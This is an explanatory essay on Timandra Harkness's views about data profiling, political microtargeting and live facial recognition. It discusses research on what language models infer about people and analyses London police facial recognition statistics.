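# Timandra Harkness on data, privacy and surveillance

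## Who is Timandra Harkness, and where does she argue about data?

Timandra Harkness is a British writer, broadcaster and comedian who argues in articles, interviews and public debates about what companies and governments may do with personal data, such as records of people's purchases, reading, income, movements and illnesses. Her subjects include targeted advertising, facial recognition cameras, Covid-19 contact-tracing apps, research on government records, and digital ID, a government-backed electronic proof of identity. She has also written two books on related themes, *Big Data: Does Size Matter?* (2016) and *Technology Is Not the Problem* (2024). "Big data" loosely means collections of records so large that only software can search them for patterns.

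She came to all this from the stage and the radio studio. By Timandra Harkness's own account her first degree was in film and drama. A degree in mathematics and statistics followed, which the Open University awarded in 2017, a year after her book on big data came out. She then took a master's in philosophy at Birkbeck College, London, and she is still a research student there. In between she formed a comedy double act with the neuroscientist Helen Pilcher, and in 2010 she co-wrote a show about the mathematics of death with the comedian Matt Parker. (They played, she reports, to average audiences of 100.3.)

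She began in journalism by winning a column-writing competition at the *Independent* newspaper with a short piece on goat-borrowing. She has since written for the *Telegraph*, the *Guardian*, the *New Statesman*, *WIRED* and the comment site *UnHerd*, among others. She made the documentary *Data, Data Everywhere* (2014) for BBC Radio 4 and has presented its series *FutureProofing* (from 2014), about where science and technology may lead. Two later series, *How to Disagree* (2018) and *Steelmanning* (2021), were about argument itself. Steelmanning a view means putting it in its strongest form before answering it.

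Harkness's standing among statisticians comes from the Royal Statistical Society (RSS), the British learned society and professional body for the field. She was a founder member of its special interest group on data ethics, according to her 2021 speaker page, Battle of Ideas' *Timandra Harkness*. The society formed the group in 2018, the year the press revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data from millions of Facebook profiles. The group's chair, Peter Elias, cited recent misuse of social media data as a reason for forming it in the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS forms new special interest group for data ethics*. Elias reported in *Data Ethics special interest group becomes fully-fledged section* that the society's council had approved the group's promotion to a permanent section in November 2020.

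Harkness gained two more senior posts in January 2024. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS announce new Council members* records that members elected her to the society's council for four years, which makes her a trustee of the charity. On 12 January Significance, the society's magazine, announced her as chair of its editorial board, succeeding the biostatistician Mario Cortina Borja, who had chaired it for 12 years. The board has up to 22 members from the British, American and Australian statistical societies. It helps the editor find and commission articles, and is responsible for ensuring that they describe and apply statistical methods correctly. According to Battle of Ideas' *Timandra Harkness*, she still held both posts when she appeared on the programme for October 2026.

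NEXT Conference's *Timandra Harkness* introduces her as "Data Scientist / Journalist". "Journalist" fits much better than "Data Scientist", because her own biography lists a statistics degree and many years of explaining data to the public, but no job analysing it.

### How records become predictions

Most of what she argues about depends on machine learning, in which a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a person wrote. A lender, for example, might know the age, postcode, income and spending of 50,000 past customers, and which of them repaid. The program starts with a crude formula that turns each customer's details into a score. It compares the scores with who actually repaid, adjusts the weight of each detail to reduce the errors, and repeats this many times. The lender's engineers then test the formula on customers they left out of this process, because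 a formula can fit old cases by luck. If it still does well, they can use it to estimate the probability that a new applicant will repay.

The applicant has told the lender nothing about repaying, and the prediction comes from what similar people did. This is profiling, which means inferring a person's traits or likely behaviour by comparing their data with other people's. More elaborate systems follow the same principle. A neural network is a mathematical model with many adjustable weights, and deep learning stacks such models in layers. *Big data, big deal?*, Green Templeton College's report of an introductory talk at the Oxford college, notes that Amazon predicts what a customer wants to buy and that Google can follow a user's interests and whereabouts.

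Simon Cooke, a direct marketer and Conservative councillor in Bradford, gave a down-to-earth explanation of why companies pay for predictions that are often wrong in *Big Data didn't win it* (2017), on his blog The View from Cullingworth. Direct marketers had been profiling people since about 1990 with geodemographics, which sorts neighbourhoods by the kind of people who live in them. The British unit is the postcode sector, with some 2,500 to 3,000 residents. A party that knows where its voters live in most of the country, but has no records for the town of Walsall, can look up which parts of Walsall resemble the places where it already does well. Facebook then lets the party advertise only around those parts of town, so people who do not fit the profile will see little of the campaign. Sending different messages to small groups chosen by their data is known as microtargeting.

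Cooke reckoned that good targeting doubles or perhaps triples the response to a mailing, which is about 0.2% when recipients are chosen at random. A firm that writes to 100,000 people would therefore hear from 200 of them without a profile and 400 to 600 with one. That gain is large enough that a profile can be worth buying, even though at least 99.4% of the people selected with it still ignore the letter and it is a poor guide to nearly every individual. These figures are one practitioner's rules of thumb for mail and political advertising, and they do not carry over to a lender or a hospital, where the outcomes are less rare and the records richer.

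He was even more doubtful about inferring personality from social media, where he thought the data was "very dirty". He cited a test by the technology site *The Register*, which had fed the opening of a Brexit speech by Theresa May, then prime minister, into software that infers personality. The software rated the author "liberal and artistic" and gave a 99% chance that the author was a man.

Governments have a different reason to want the data. They already hold records on nearly everyone, but in separate departments, and the records become more useful when joined. Battle of Ideas' *Can our data be used for good?*, the organisers' introduction to a 2021 debate, gives two examples. Linked health and school records can show what extra support children with a given condition need in class, and employment records can show how people get out of low-paid work. Both uses concern groups, but the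 same linked records could also be used to score a named child or worker, and most of the political disputes begin with that use.

### The Battle of Ideas

Harkness has most often discussed these questions at the Battle of Ideas, an annual debating festival in London. The Academy of Ideas, formerly the Institute of Ideas, has run it since 2005. The programme for Battle of Ideas (2018) advertised more than 400 speakers and over 100 debates in one weekend at the Barbican arts centre, under the slogan "Free speech allowed". By 2021 the festival had moved to Church House in Westminster.

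Its organisers have political views of their own. In her welcome to the 2018 festival, Claire Fox, the academy's director, wrote that "progressives" were leading "illiberal assaults on free speech". Powerbase's *Battle of Ideas*, an entry in a critical wiki about lobbying and political networks, places the festival in the "libertarian, anti-environmental LM network", the circle around a defunct magazine that began as *Living Marxism*. It describes all the chairs and around half the speakers as associates of that network. It also quotes Fox as saying "we have a position in the debates we organise" when asked whether her institute promotes debate or one side of it.

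The quotation is good evidence about the organisers. The claim about the chairs is much weaker, since Powerbase gives no count to support it and, taken literally, it would make Harkness an associate merely because she has chaired sessions. The 2015 speaker list, reproduced in the same entry, includes a Labour peer, the head of Greenpeace in the Netherlands, the chief executive of the mental health charity Mind and the director of Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against surveillance. Powerbase also reports that three research councils gave the festival and its schools competition £330,000 of public money between 2007 and 2011, and that the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, awarded a further £875,000 in 2011. Powerbase lists these grants as a criticism, but they are also a sign that mainstream funders of science thought the debates worth having.

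### Where she chaired and where she spoke

The sessions that Harkness chaired reveal something about her interests but very little about her opinions, because a chair puts questions and keeps time. An early one was a panel on the limits of big data with Sheila Bird, a statistician at the Medical Research Council's Biostatistics Unit, and Marion Oswald, a lawyer who headed the Centre for Information Rights at the University of Winchester. (Harkness later became a visiting fellow at Oswald's centre, a post she held in 2021.) The debate took place on Sunday 19 October 2014, but the festival put the recording online only in April 2024, as Battle of Ideas' *Big Data, big danger?* (2024). An advance notice on HUM-MOLGEN, a genetics news site, gives the same date and calls it the tenth annual festival, which fits a start in 2005. The notice lists Harkness as an invited speaker, while the later archive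 lists her as the chair.

The organisers of that session wrote its introduction, which is full of scepticism about data. They complain that figures can stand in for political principle, and they warn that officials might pick out people likely to commit crimes or become obese and intervene before anything has happened. A reader could easily mistake these lines for Harkness's, because data has long been her subject.

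She also chaired a 2018 debate on drones, which Battle of Ideas held in partnership with the air traffic control company NATS, whose safety director sat on the panel. Outside the festival, she has chaired the Data Debates since 2016, a series set up by the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and AI, and the British Library. Knowledge Quarter's *Fake news, Brexit and Trump* advertised an evening on personal data and elections, where her panel included Jonathan Bamford of the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson. Some time after May 2024, the British Library's *AI Debate* announced her as chair of a debate on whether AI will make people happier.

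Harkness's appearances as a speaker on data begin with her first book, which she discussed at the festival around its publication in 2016. She spoke with Will Moy, the director of the fact-checking charity Full Fact, the technology journalist Zulfikar Abbany and the scientist Alex Powlesland. In October 2017 the line-up for a session on whether big data had won the Brexit referendum for Leave and the White House for Donald Trump included Harkness, Cooke, Jamie Bartlett of the think tank Demos, and Carole Cadwalladr, the *Observer* journalist who was investigating Cambridge Analytica. Cooke's blog post is the text of his opening remarks, in which he said five things had mattered: targeting, strong branding, a clear call to action, supporters who spread the message unasked, and dreadful opponents. The post does not include Harkness's reply, and his argument can't be taken as hers.

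In May 2018 Harkness sat on the panel *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Ethical?* at the Hay Festival, a literary festival in Wales. She returned in 2024 for *AI*, a conversation with the writer Mark Stevenson about whether there was anything to fear from AI. She also gave an interview to the podcast On the rADAr about big data and its part in the 2016 American election, in front of an audience at a literary festival in Richmond.

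She spoke again at the Battle of Ideas on 10 October 2021, in the debate on research with public data. Jacob Reynolds of the Academy of Ideas was the chair, according to *Can our data be used for good?*, WORLDwrite's page for a film of the event. The other speakers were Emma Gordon, who directed a national programme for research on government records; the futurist Tracey Follows; and Guy Herbert of NO2ID, which campaigns against identity databases.

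WORLDwrite, a charity that films many of the festival's debates, briefly reports one argument she made there. According to its *The robots are coming*, she told a panel in an unspecified year that people's ideas of what robots could do are "not nearly ambitious enough". This is one sentence from an admiring summary, but it suggests that she does not dislike technology as such, even when she objects to a particular use of it.

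Her role at several events is unclear. The 2021 festival linked her to three further sessions, on free speech, "nudging" by governments and how to argue in polarised times, but didn't show whether she spoke or chaired. Battle of Ideas' *Are drones ready for take-off?*, about a session on 18 October 2026, also leaves her role unclear. Its introduction covers parcel deliveries, the war in Ukraine, and worries about surveillance and privacy, and notes that in Britain anyone who flies a drone with a camera now needs an operator ID. MCC Budapest Summit's *Timandra Harkness* shows that she was on the bill of a conference run by Mathias Corvinus Collegium, a Hungarian college, in 2024 or later, but gives neither the session nor the date.

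Her solo talks and writing are better sources for her own opinions, especially a 2019 lecture on what she called the "personalised century" and her articles against facial recognition in streets and shops.

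## What does she think a data profile knows about a person?

Harkness gave a lecture on the "personalised century" in 2019, at a summer school called The Academy. According to the summary by Ideas Matter, the podcast that published it, the twentieth century was the age of mass production, mass media and mass politics, and customised goods, social media and identity politics are now replacing them. Technology makes this change possible by profiling everyone through "the data we sweat at every turn". Harkness argued that, ironically, the person is disappearing from this personalised world. She explained how this happens in a June 2024 interview with the writer Iona Italia for the online magazine *Quillette*, titled *The Problem Isn't Technology, It's Us*.

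### How the software made her a man of 30

After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Harkness wanted to know how accurately data could profile someone's psychology. She filled in an online personality questionnaire from the Psychometrics Centre at Cambridge University, then gave the centre's software access to her Twitter account and compared the results. The two sets of personality scores differed slightly. The software also inferred from her tweets, wrongly in both cases, that she was male and about 30.

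Harkness (2024) recalled in *The narcissism of the digital world*, an extract from her second book, that Twitter had independently classed her as a man. It showed her the interests it had assigned her, including maths, motorcycles, science, politics and engineering, and she admitted that she would have guessed a man from that list too. The mistake helped explain why she saw adverts for watches and beard-care products.

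The Cambridge software was almost certainly Apply Magic Sauce, the centre's public demonstration. It scores people much as a lender scores applicants, by comparing them with earlier cases, but it uses their writing instead of their income and postcode. It gives sex as a probability, so a "female" score of 0.2 means a 20% chance that the writer is a woman and an 80% chance that the writer is a man.

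If Harkness is one of 100 people who tweet similarly about engineering and motorcycles, and 80 of them are men, "male" is the best guess for each person, but it is wrong for all 20 women, including her. The software guesses age in a similar way, giving roughly the typical age of people who write like her.

The tool's published accuracy is respectable. Apply Magic Sauce's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a correlation of 0.76 between real age and age predicted from text, which leaves about 42% of the variation in age unexplained. For sex, the text model scores 0.78, meaning that in a random pair of one woman and one man, the woman gets the higher "female" score 78% of the time. A model that uses Facebook Likes scores 0.93. Harkness had tried the text model, the weaker of the two at predicting sex. It was probably trained on Facebook posts, since the centre built its personality model from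 14 million of them. Her story shows how these errors arise, but one case isn't enough to tell how common they are.

The same page tells users who complain of mistakes that results "may not always correspond with your own estimation of your self". That is a fair answer if the disputed result is introversion, but a poor one if it is a date of birth.

Harkness's larger point is that people and software know a person in different ways. She told Italia that people predict each other by imagining what they would do in the other person's place and correcting for how that person differs from them. Software only works out where someone's data sits among everyone else's, which is why she jokes that "on average" she is a 30-year-old man. She now rejects the slogan that big data knows you better than you know yourself, which she had "shamelessly" used to sell her first book.

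People also judge strangers by type, as Harkness did when she guessed from the list of interests. And software can, in one sense, know a person better than a friend does. Cambridge Judge Business School describes a study of 86,220 volunteers in which David Stillwell, Wu Youyou and Michal Kosinski compared personality judgements made from Facebook Likes with those made by the volunteers' friends. The software's judgements were closer to the volunteers' own questionnaire answers. Harkness can accept that result, because a friend who misjudges someone's extraversion score may still understand why that person left their job.

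### Auctions, and what a mistake costs

Advertisers use these profiles in real-time bidding, an automatic auction of an advertising slot while a web page loads. The company that fills the slot, often Google or Meta, tells possible buyers the place, the time and the categories that the viewer seems to fall into. The buyers' software then places bids. The highest usually wins, though the company may also apply rules, for instance to stop the same advert from appearing repeatedly. In an example Harkness took from an advertising platform's own guide, reaching a soccer fan might cost $1, and reaching a male soccer fan in Argentina $1.32.

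She thought someone had first described the technique in the 1980s, but said she was not sure. That is too early for auctions on web pages. Tim Berners-Lee proposed the World Wide Web in 1989, banner adverts arrived in 1994, and exchanges began auctioning single page views in real time in the late 2000s.

Harkness says an advertiser only has to be "right enough of the time", and her prices help to show why advertisers tolerate mistakes. If a shop wants only Argentine men and a profile is wrong about one viewer in four, then at $1.32 a viewer the shop pays $1.76 for each man it wants. If such men make up one in 20 of all soccer fans, advertising to all soccer fans at $1 a viewer would cost the shop $20 for each Argentine man.

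She argues that diagnosis is different, and so is identifying people who might be dangerous. If an illness affects one person in 1,000, then 100 people in a group of 100,000 will have it. A test that catches every case but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people will flag those 100 and also 4,995 people who are not ill. Police get false alerts for the same reason when they scan a crowd for a few wanted faces.

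This is a sound distinction, but job adverts do not fit it neatly. Italia pointed out, and Harkness agreed, that if men click more often on an advert for a technical job, a system designed to maximise clicks will show it to fewer and fewer women. "I could have been head of Microsoft by now," Harkness joked. The prediction may be accurate, and the harm comes from acting on it. The employer loses a few applicants, but a woman who never sees the advert loses the chance of a job without knowing it. Gambling adverts are a worse case, because the more accurately a system finds the people most likely to gamble, the more harm it does. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, studied the adverts that Australian volunteers saw on Facebook and found that poorer and otherwise vulnerable groups saw more gambling adverts.

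### Political messages that other voters cannot see

Harkness accepts that politicians try to persuade people, which she calls "the bread and butter of politics". Parties have long printed one leaflet for Woolwich and another for Kensington, two very different parts of London. With microtargeting, they can send different messages to neighbours on one street, test several versions and drop those that get no response. Microtargeting bothers her because "I don't know what other people are getting". Voters who have seen different promises can't easily argue about them together.

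She is sceptical about how well the technique works. In her 2024 essay she told journalists who blamed it for Brexit and Trump that they "should relax". The Psychologist reports that about 270,000 people installed the app behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and that it yielded information on 50 million people. Having that data doesn't prove that the company changed many votes.

The largest recent test supports her. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after. Some of the models had information about the participant, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it, or their age, sex and party. This personalisation added 0.43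 points to the average shift in opinion, and no version of it added more than 1 point. Telling the model to use many facts and pieces of evidence did far more, raising the shift from 8.34 points to 10.60.

A smaller experiment seems to contradict this. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites Salvi and colleagues (2025) for the finding that personalisation raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%, which would turn an even chance into one of about 64%. But according to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), that experiment compared GPT-4, given personal details, with human debaters, so the figure combines the effect of the details with the effect of arguing with a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues isolated the effect of the details, so their estimate is the better guide, although richer profiles than theirs might have a larger effect.

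Harkness's main objection would stand even if microtargeting changed no votes. The best reply to her is that letters and doorstep conversations were always private, and that platforms now keep public libraries of political adverts. But these libraries are only a partial remedy, because they do not capture the personalised stream that each user sees, as Chen and colleagues point out. Chatbots make her worry more serious. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, and a voter who reads a false claim in a private chat has no shared leaflet to discuss with neighbours.

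### The wish to be recognised

Harkness's explanation of why people put up with tracking they dislike has shifted over the years. In 2019 she called personalisation "as much a cultural and psychological shift as a technological one", in the abstract printed in Learning News' *Learning Technologies 2020 opening address*. NEXT Conference's notes on her September 2021 talk in Hamburg list three causes: technology, choice and identity. She said people who can choose how to live are less sure they chose well, so they want others to affirm the result. They feel the world is being sorted for them, when in fact "we're being sorted for others".

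By 2024 Harkness had come to see identity as the main reason people accept intrusive technology. The idea came to her when fashion companies invited her to Berlin to talk about data. People have always used clothes to tell others who they are, and she decided that they use social media for the same purpose. She now argues that people want others to see them as they see themselves, which is also why they resent both being profiled and being profiled wrongly.

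Her own experience supports this only in part. She was "outraged" when Twitter showed her an advert for Aston Villa shirts, although her profile picture showed her in a Liverpool hat. But when Twitter eventually worked out that she was a woman, she disliked the new adverts and changed the setting back to "man", choosing to be misrecognised because the adverts were better. In the University of Cambridge's *How to read a digital footprint*, Vesselin Popov of the Psychometrics Centre suggested the simpler motive that everyone has to suffer advertising, so it may as well be for things they might want. Harkness also writes that much of the data is collected without people's knowledge, and nobody can accept what they don't know about. The wish for recognition is a good explanation of why people post so much about themselves, but it explains less well why they let companies follow them around the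 web.

### What current language models can infer

Her experiment used an older kind of software, and language models can now make similar guesses without being trained for the task. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, asked GPT-4o to tell Republicans from Democrats by what they had written on subjects other than politics. It scored 0.69 for users of a debating site and 0.80 for users of Reddit, on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect result is 1. The Reddit users were popular members of partisan forums, which probably made them easier to classify.

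Even the adverts a person sees reveal a good deal about them. Chen and colleagues used a Google model to infer personal details from the Facebook adverts shown to 891 Australians. The model correctly inferred sex for 76% of them and party preference, out of five options, for 42%. It chose the right income bracket, out of 12, for only 9%, about what chance would give.

The kind of error Harkness describes still occurs. Brianne Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers and asked them to match each to its author: a boy of 17, a woman of 28 or a man of 45. The boy had written the most formal answer. Claude Fable 5 identified him correctly in 33 of 36 trials. DeepSeek V4 took him for an adult in 38 of 42, with an average confidence of 88% across the three answers. When Lee removed the list of options, even Fable 5 came close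 to his age only 26% of the time. Lee chose the texts to defy stereotypes, so her results don't measure how often models misjudge ordinary writers, but they do show that a strong model can still misjudge a writer's age because of his style.

Personality is harder to infer, especially for unusual people. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave older models the posts of 125 Facebook users and had them answer a personality test as each user. On a five-point scale, GPT-4's average error for openness to experience was 0.5, but it was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of users, because its answers stayed close to those of a typical user.

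*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) is the most direct test of Harkness's contrast between a distribution and an individual. It splits each person's answer to a survey question into the average answer and that person's deviation from it. Across four datasets, language models given a description of the person explained only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in these deviations. Predicting the average answer for everybody was more accurate than using the model. Roughly 61% of the variation in the deviations persisted when people answered the same questions again about four weeks later, so the deviations were not mostly noise. In one of the datasets, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1.

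That dataset came from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), in which Peng, Gui and colleagues built a "digital twin" of each participant from answers to more than 500 questions. The twins were 74.8% accurate, against 74.6% for models given only 14 demographic facts. Park and colleagues reported that twins built from two-hour interviews matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. But Ahn and colleagues note that a model can score well on such a measure by giving the answers most people give.

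Harkness is largely right that these systems place people in a distribution. Better inference has not yet overturned her argument, but may still weaken it, because the records hold more about individuals than language models currently extract. In two of the datasets, Ahn and colleagues found that an ordinary statistical model, trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, explained two to three times as much of the deviations as the language model did.

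Better inference has already made the privacy problem worse, because anyone can now cheaply do what once took specialists and large datasets. Software can expose people without understanding them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed the names and links from 338 online profiles, and AI agents correctly identified 67% of the owners. About nine in ten of the names the agents proposed were right. These people had linked their accounts to their real names, so they were easier to find than most, but a similar search could expose someone who had good reason to stay anonymous.

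## Why does she oppose live facial recognition in streets and shops?

Live facial recognition is software that scans the faces of passers-by and immediately compares them with a watchlist of stored faces. It reports only that a face resembles one on the list and, unlike an advertiser's profile, infers nothing about anyone's tastes. Harkness has argued against it in two pieces for *UnHerd*. In the first, Harkness (2025) wrote about Facewatch, a company that supplies the technology to shops, and then about the police. The second, a shorter comment in UnHerd (2026), appeared in the week in June when London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) announced fixed cameras for Soho and the West End.

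She argues that cameras will do little about petty crime while police and courts lack the resources to follow up. She also objects on principle, because she thinks people should be free to walk down a street without an identity check.

### How a face becomes an alert

A camera films a stretch of pavement, and software finds each face. A neural network turns the face into a template, a list of numbers that is similar for pictures of the same person and different for different people. The system compares this template with the template of every face on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score reaches the operator's chosen threshold, the system sends an alert. A police officer or shop worker looks at the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person.

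The Met used a threshold of 0.64 throughout 2026, so a pair of faces scoring 0.70 triggered an alert and a pair scoring 0.60 did not. A lower threshold would catch more wanted people whose stored photographs are old or blurred, but it would also flag more strangers who look like them. A longer watchlist also makes flagging strangers more likely, because every extra face is another possible lookalike.

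Harkness wrote in 2026 that the system "only captures" a person's image if it finds a match. "Keeps" would be more accurate, because the software has to capture every face to compare it. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) says the force immediately and permanently deletes the biometric data of people it is not looking for. Harkness's two pieces are about the live cameras, but the force also uses facial recognition to search recorded footage for suspects after a crime, and has announced a six-month trial in which a few officers can use it to identify someone in front of them.

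### Facewatch and the shopkeeper's case

Harkness begins her essay with the case for live facial recognition. Simon Gordon owned Gordon's, London's oldest wine bar, which had about 15 crimes a month, mostly pickpocketing. Two of his friends had their wallets stolen there. Police rarely pursue thefts this small (the usual threshold for shoplifting is £200), so in 2010 he founded Facewatch, which began as a system for sharing CCTV footage. It now offers live facial recognition, and Harkness says it covers most British high streets. With shoplifting at a record high, she finds it "obvious" why shopkeepers want it.

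She also reports Facewatch's defence that it complies with data protection law and adds people to its watchlist only when CCTV or a witness shows that they committed a crime. It deletes faces that match nobody. The Information Commissioner's Office concluded that preventing retail crime was a legitimate purpose for the system, and its general test is whether a use is necessary and proportionate.

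Harkness objects that a shop camera scans everyone who comes in, whereas people who unlock a phone with their face have chosen to do so. She argues that a sign in the window turns each visit into "an unwitting act of consent". She also objects that the company is acting on accusations that no court has tested, and quotes Big Brother Watch's fear that people will be barred from local shops "at the discretion of a security guard".

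Harkness gives the example of a woman from Manchester whom Facewatch's system wrongly listed for stealing £10 worth of toilet roll from a branch of Home Bargains. The woman found out only when she went back, an alarm sounded and guards told her to leave. Home Bargains told her to contact Facewatch, which did not answer her emails for a long time. Until it did, she could not enter any shop that used the system without setting off an alert.

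The software seems to have recognised this woman correctly, but the watchlist was wrong. Better face matching would only have made her exclusion more reliable, which is why it matters so much who compiles the list. The police list people wanted by the courts or police, people under court-imposed conditions and, as Harkness notes, some victims and vulnerable people. Someone the police stop by mistake can prove who they are on the spot, complain to the force or challenge its policy in court. A shop's list starts with an accusation by staff. The accused can ask the company to disclose and correct the data it holds on them, complain to the Information Commissioner or sue, but only once they find out they are on the list.

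Harkness gives no figure for how often Facewatch's entries are wrong, and one bad case isn't enough to tell. She also doesn't offer shopkeepers like Gordon another remedy. She asks for regulation of private and police systems but does not demand a ban.

### How often the police cameras are wrong

The police publish much more. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every deployment from 6 January to 16 October. On 9 April, for example, cameras on Harlesden High Street in north-west London scanned about 5,998 faces against a watchlist of 17,849, making some 107 million comparisons in less than six hours. The system produced nine alerts. Eight were correct and one was false, meaning that the person flagged was not the person on the watchlist.

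The single false alert gives an error rate of about 0.017% when measured against all 5,998 scans, but 11% when measured against the nine alerts. An ordinary passer-by had roughly one chance in 6,000 of setting off a false alert, while an officer responding to an alert had one chance in nine of approaching the wrong person. The rates differ so much because nearly all of the 5,998 people set off no alert.

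The results in Harlesden that day were unusually bad. The rows for 2026 add up to 295 deployments, about 4.65 million faces, 2,878 alerts and 1,496 arrests. (Someone who passed the cameras on ten days is counted as ten faces.) Only 17 alerts were confirmed as false, about 0.0004% of scans and 0.6% of alerts. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* says the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025.

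When fewer of the people being sought walk past the cameras, a larger share of alerts will be wrong, as with a test for a rare illness. A trial by London's rail police may be an example. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the trial scanned more than 500,000 faces, cost £320,000, and produced one false match and no arrests.

Harkness accepts that the technology has become more accurate but says it still misidentifies non-white and female faces more often. In its 2026 press release *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the Met counters that the National Physical Laboratory found the system balanced by ethnicity and sex at the thresholds the force uses. Yet eight of the ten people the system wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were black. The Met said this was a very small sample and the imbalance was not statistically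 significant, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*.

Whether that is right depends on how many of the passers-by were black. If 30% were, and the software treated everyone alike, eight or more of ten false alerts would fall on black people in only about one such year in 600. If half were, it would happen in about one year in 18, which statisticians would usually put down to chance. The Met often puts its cameras in parts of London with large black populations, so ten cases can't settle the question, but they aren't reassuring.

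The Met says it has never arrested anyone because of a false alert. Of those ten people, officers did not stop four and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. South East Londoner reports that, in an earlier case, officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes even though he showed them identification. His case illustrates Harkness's point that a resemblance can oblige an innocent person to prove who they are.

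### Will it deter petty crime?

In her 2026 comment Harkness considered how the Met's plan might work as intended. The force draws up a watchlist no more than 24 hours before each deployment, so it could in theory spot someone on CCTV stealing a phone on Monday and stop them on Tuesday. It may also list previous offenders whom it suspects of being about to offend again in that area. If these people knew the cameras were there, they might behave better or go somewhere else.

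Harkness thinks the expansion of live facial recognition is "unlikely to actually prevent any crime", because police and courts lack the resources to deter thieves. Those who expect to get away with it will change their minds only after many arrests, followed by court appearances and real penalties. She points out that owners of stolen phones can already track them, but few find the police willing to go and get them, even with an exact address.

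That last claim is too strong. Between the start of 2024 and the spring of 2026, the Met made more than 2,100 arrests using the technology, and over 1,400 people were charged or cautioned, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. About a quarter of the arrests were for offences involving violence against women and girls. In Lewisham in 2025, the cameras picked out a registered sex offender who was under a court order not to hide his internet history. Officers found that he was hiding it, and he went to prison for the breach. Taking such people off the streets probably prevents some crimes even if it deters no one else.

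But most of this work is different from what Harkness was discussing. Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* reports that of the 962 people arrested in the year to September 2025, 549 were wanted by the courts. (Harkness gave 962 as the total for 2025 "alone", but the count starts in September 2024.) In these cases somebody had already followed up the original offence, and the cameras found a person who had failed to appear or had broken a condition. The cameras are good at finding fugitives, but that is little evidence of whether they deter a shoplifter whom nobody is looking for.

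The Met's best evidence on deterrence comes from Croydon in south London, where it fixed cameras to street furniture at both ends of the high street. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, crime in the area fell by 10.5% between October 2025 and March 2026, compared with the same months a year earlier. The pilot led to 173 arrests. At one every 35 minutes, the cameras must have run for only about 100 hours in six months. This may have cut crime for the whole period, since a few prolific offenders can do a lot of damage and others may have stayed away. But a before-and-after comparison in one place can't separate the effect of the cameras from that of the extra officers beside them, or from changes in crime elsewhere in London. It also can't show whether thieves moved to the next high street, as Harkness suggested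 they might.

Police in Croydon followed up on arrests more often than her argument implies. The Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new live facial recognition pilot in Croydon* reports that police had arrested 249 people there through live facial recognition since the start of 2024, and had charged or cautioned 193 of them (78%). But a charge still falls short of the "deterrent penalties" she had in mind, and many of these cases were serious, so her doubt about petty theft remains reasonable. A trial comparing similar high streets with and without cameras could test it.

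### The silent checkpoint

Harkness's other objection, which doesn't depend on crime figures, is that people are losing the freedom to move in public without showing "biometric ID — our faces — at the silent checkpoint". British police have no general power to make people in the street identify themselves, and she thinks the cameras have brought in something close to it without most people noticing.

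If the software never made a mistake, there would be no basis for the 17 false alerts or the complaint that a lookalike might have to show a passport. Her practical objection would remain, because it concerns what police and courts do after an alert, but more money or good evidence of less crime could answer it. Her objection of principle would still apply even then, because the cameras would check everybody, including the overwhelming majority whom nobody has reason to suspect. A perfect system would also make the watchlist more powerful, because nobody on it could walk past unnoticed.

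People on the watchlist are not always wanted for arrest. In 2026, just under half of the alerts did not lead to an arrest, although nearly all the matches were correct. Big Brother Watch made the same point about the previous year in *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners*. Some of the people who were not arrested were under conditions that officers wanted to check, and supporters count those checks as a benefit.

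The Met describes each list as "bespoke", but their similar lengths suggest little local tailoring. On the same day, cameras in Harlesden searched for 17,849 people and cameras on Tottenham Court Road searched for 17,840. The two lists could hold different names, but the Met is probably using one large citywide list with small changes. The lists also grew from about 16,800 people in January 2026 to about 18,600 in October.

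Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, denies that live facial recognition is secret surveillance. He says signs mark every deployment and trained officers review each alert. In Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026), he argued that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals". Dee Corsi, who runs the business group New West End Company, welcomed the West End cameras in ADS's *Met to introduce LFR across London's West End*.

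Another, more direct reply to Harkness is that the system checks faces against a watchlist of some 18,000 people without identifying most passers-by. It deletes the template of anyone who does not match, much as an officer who had memorised the wanted posters might glance at a crowd and forget it. Her warning that "everything you do" will be monitored goes well beyond this. The Met's cameras ran for a few hours at a time, in one or two places on a typical day, and kept no record of where everybody went.

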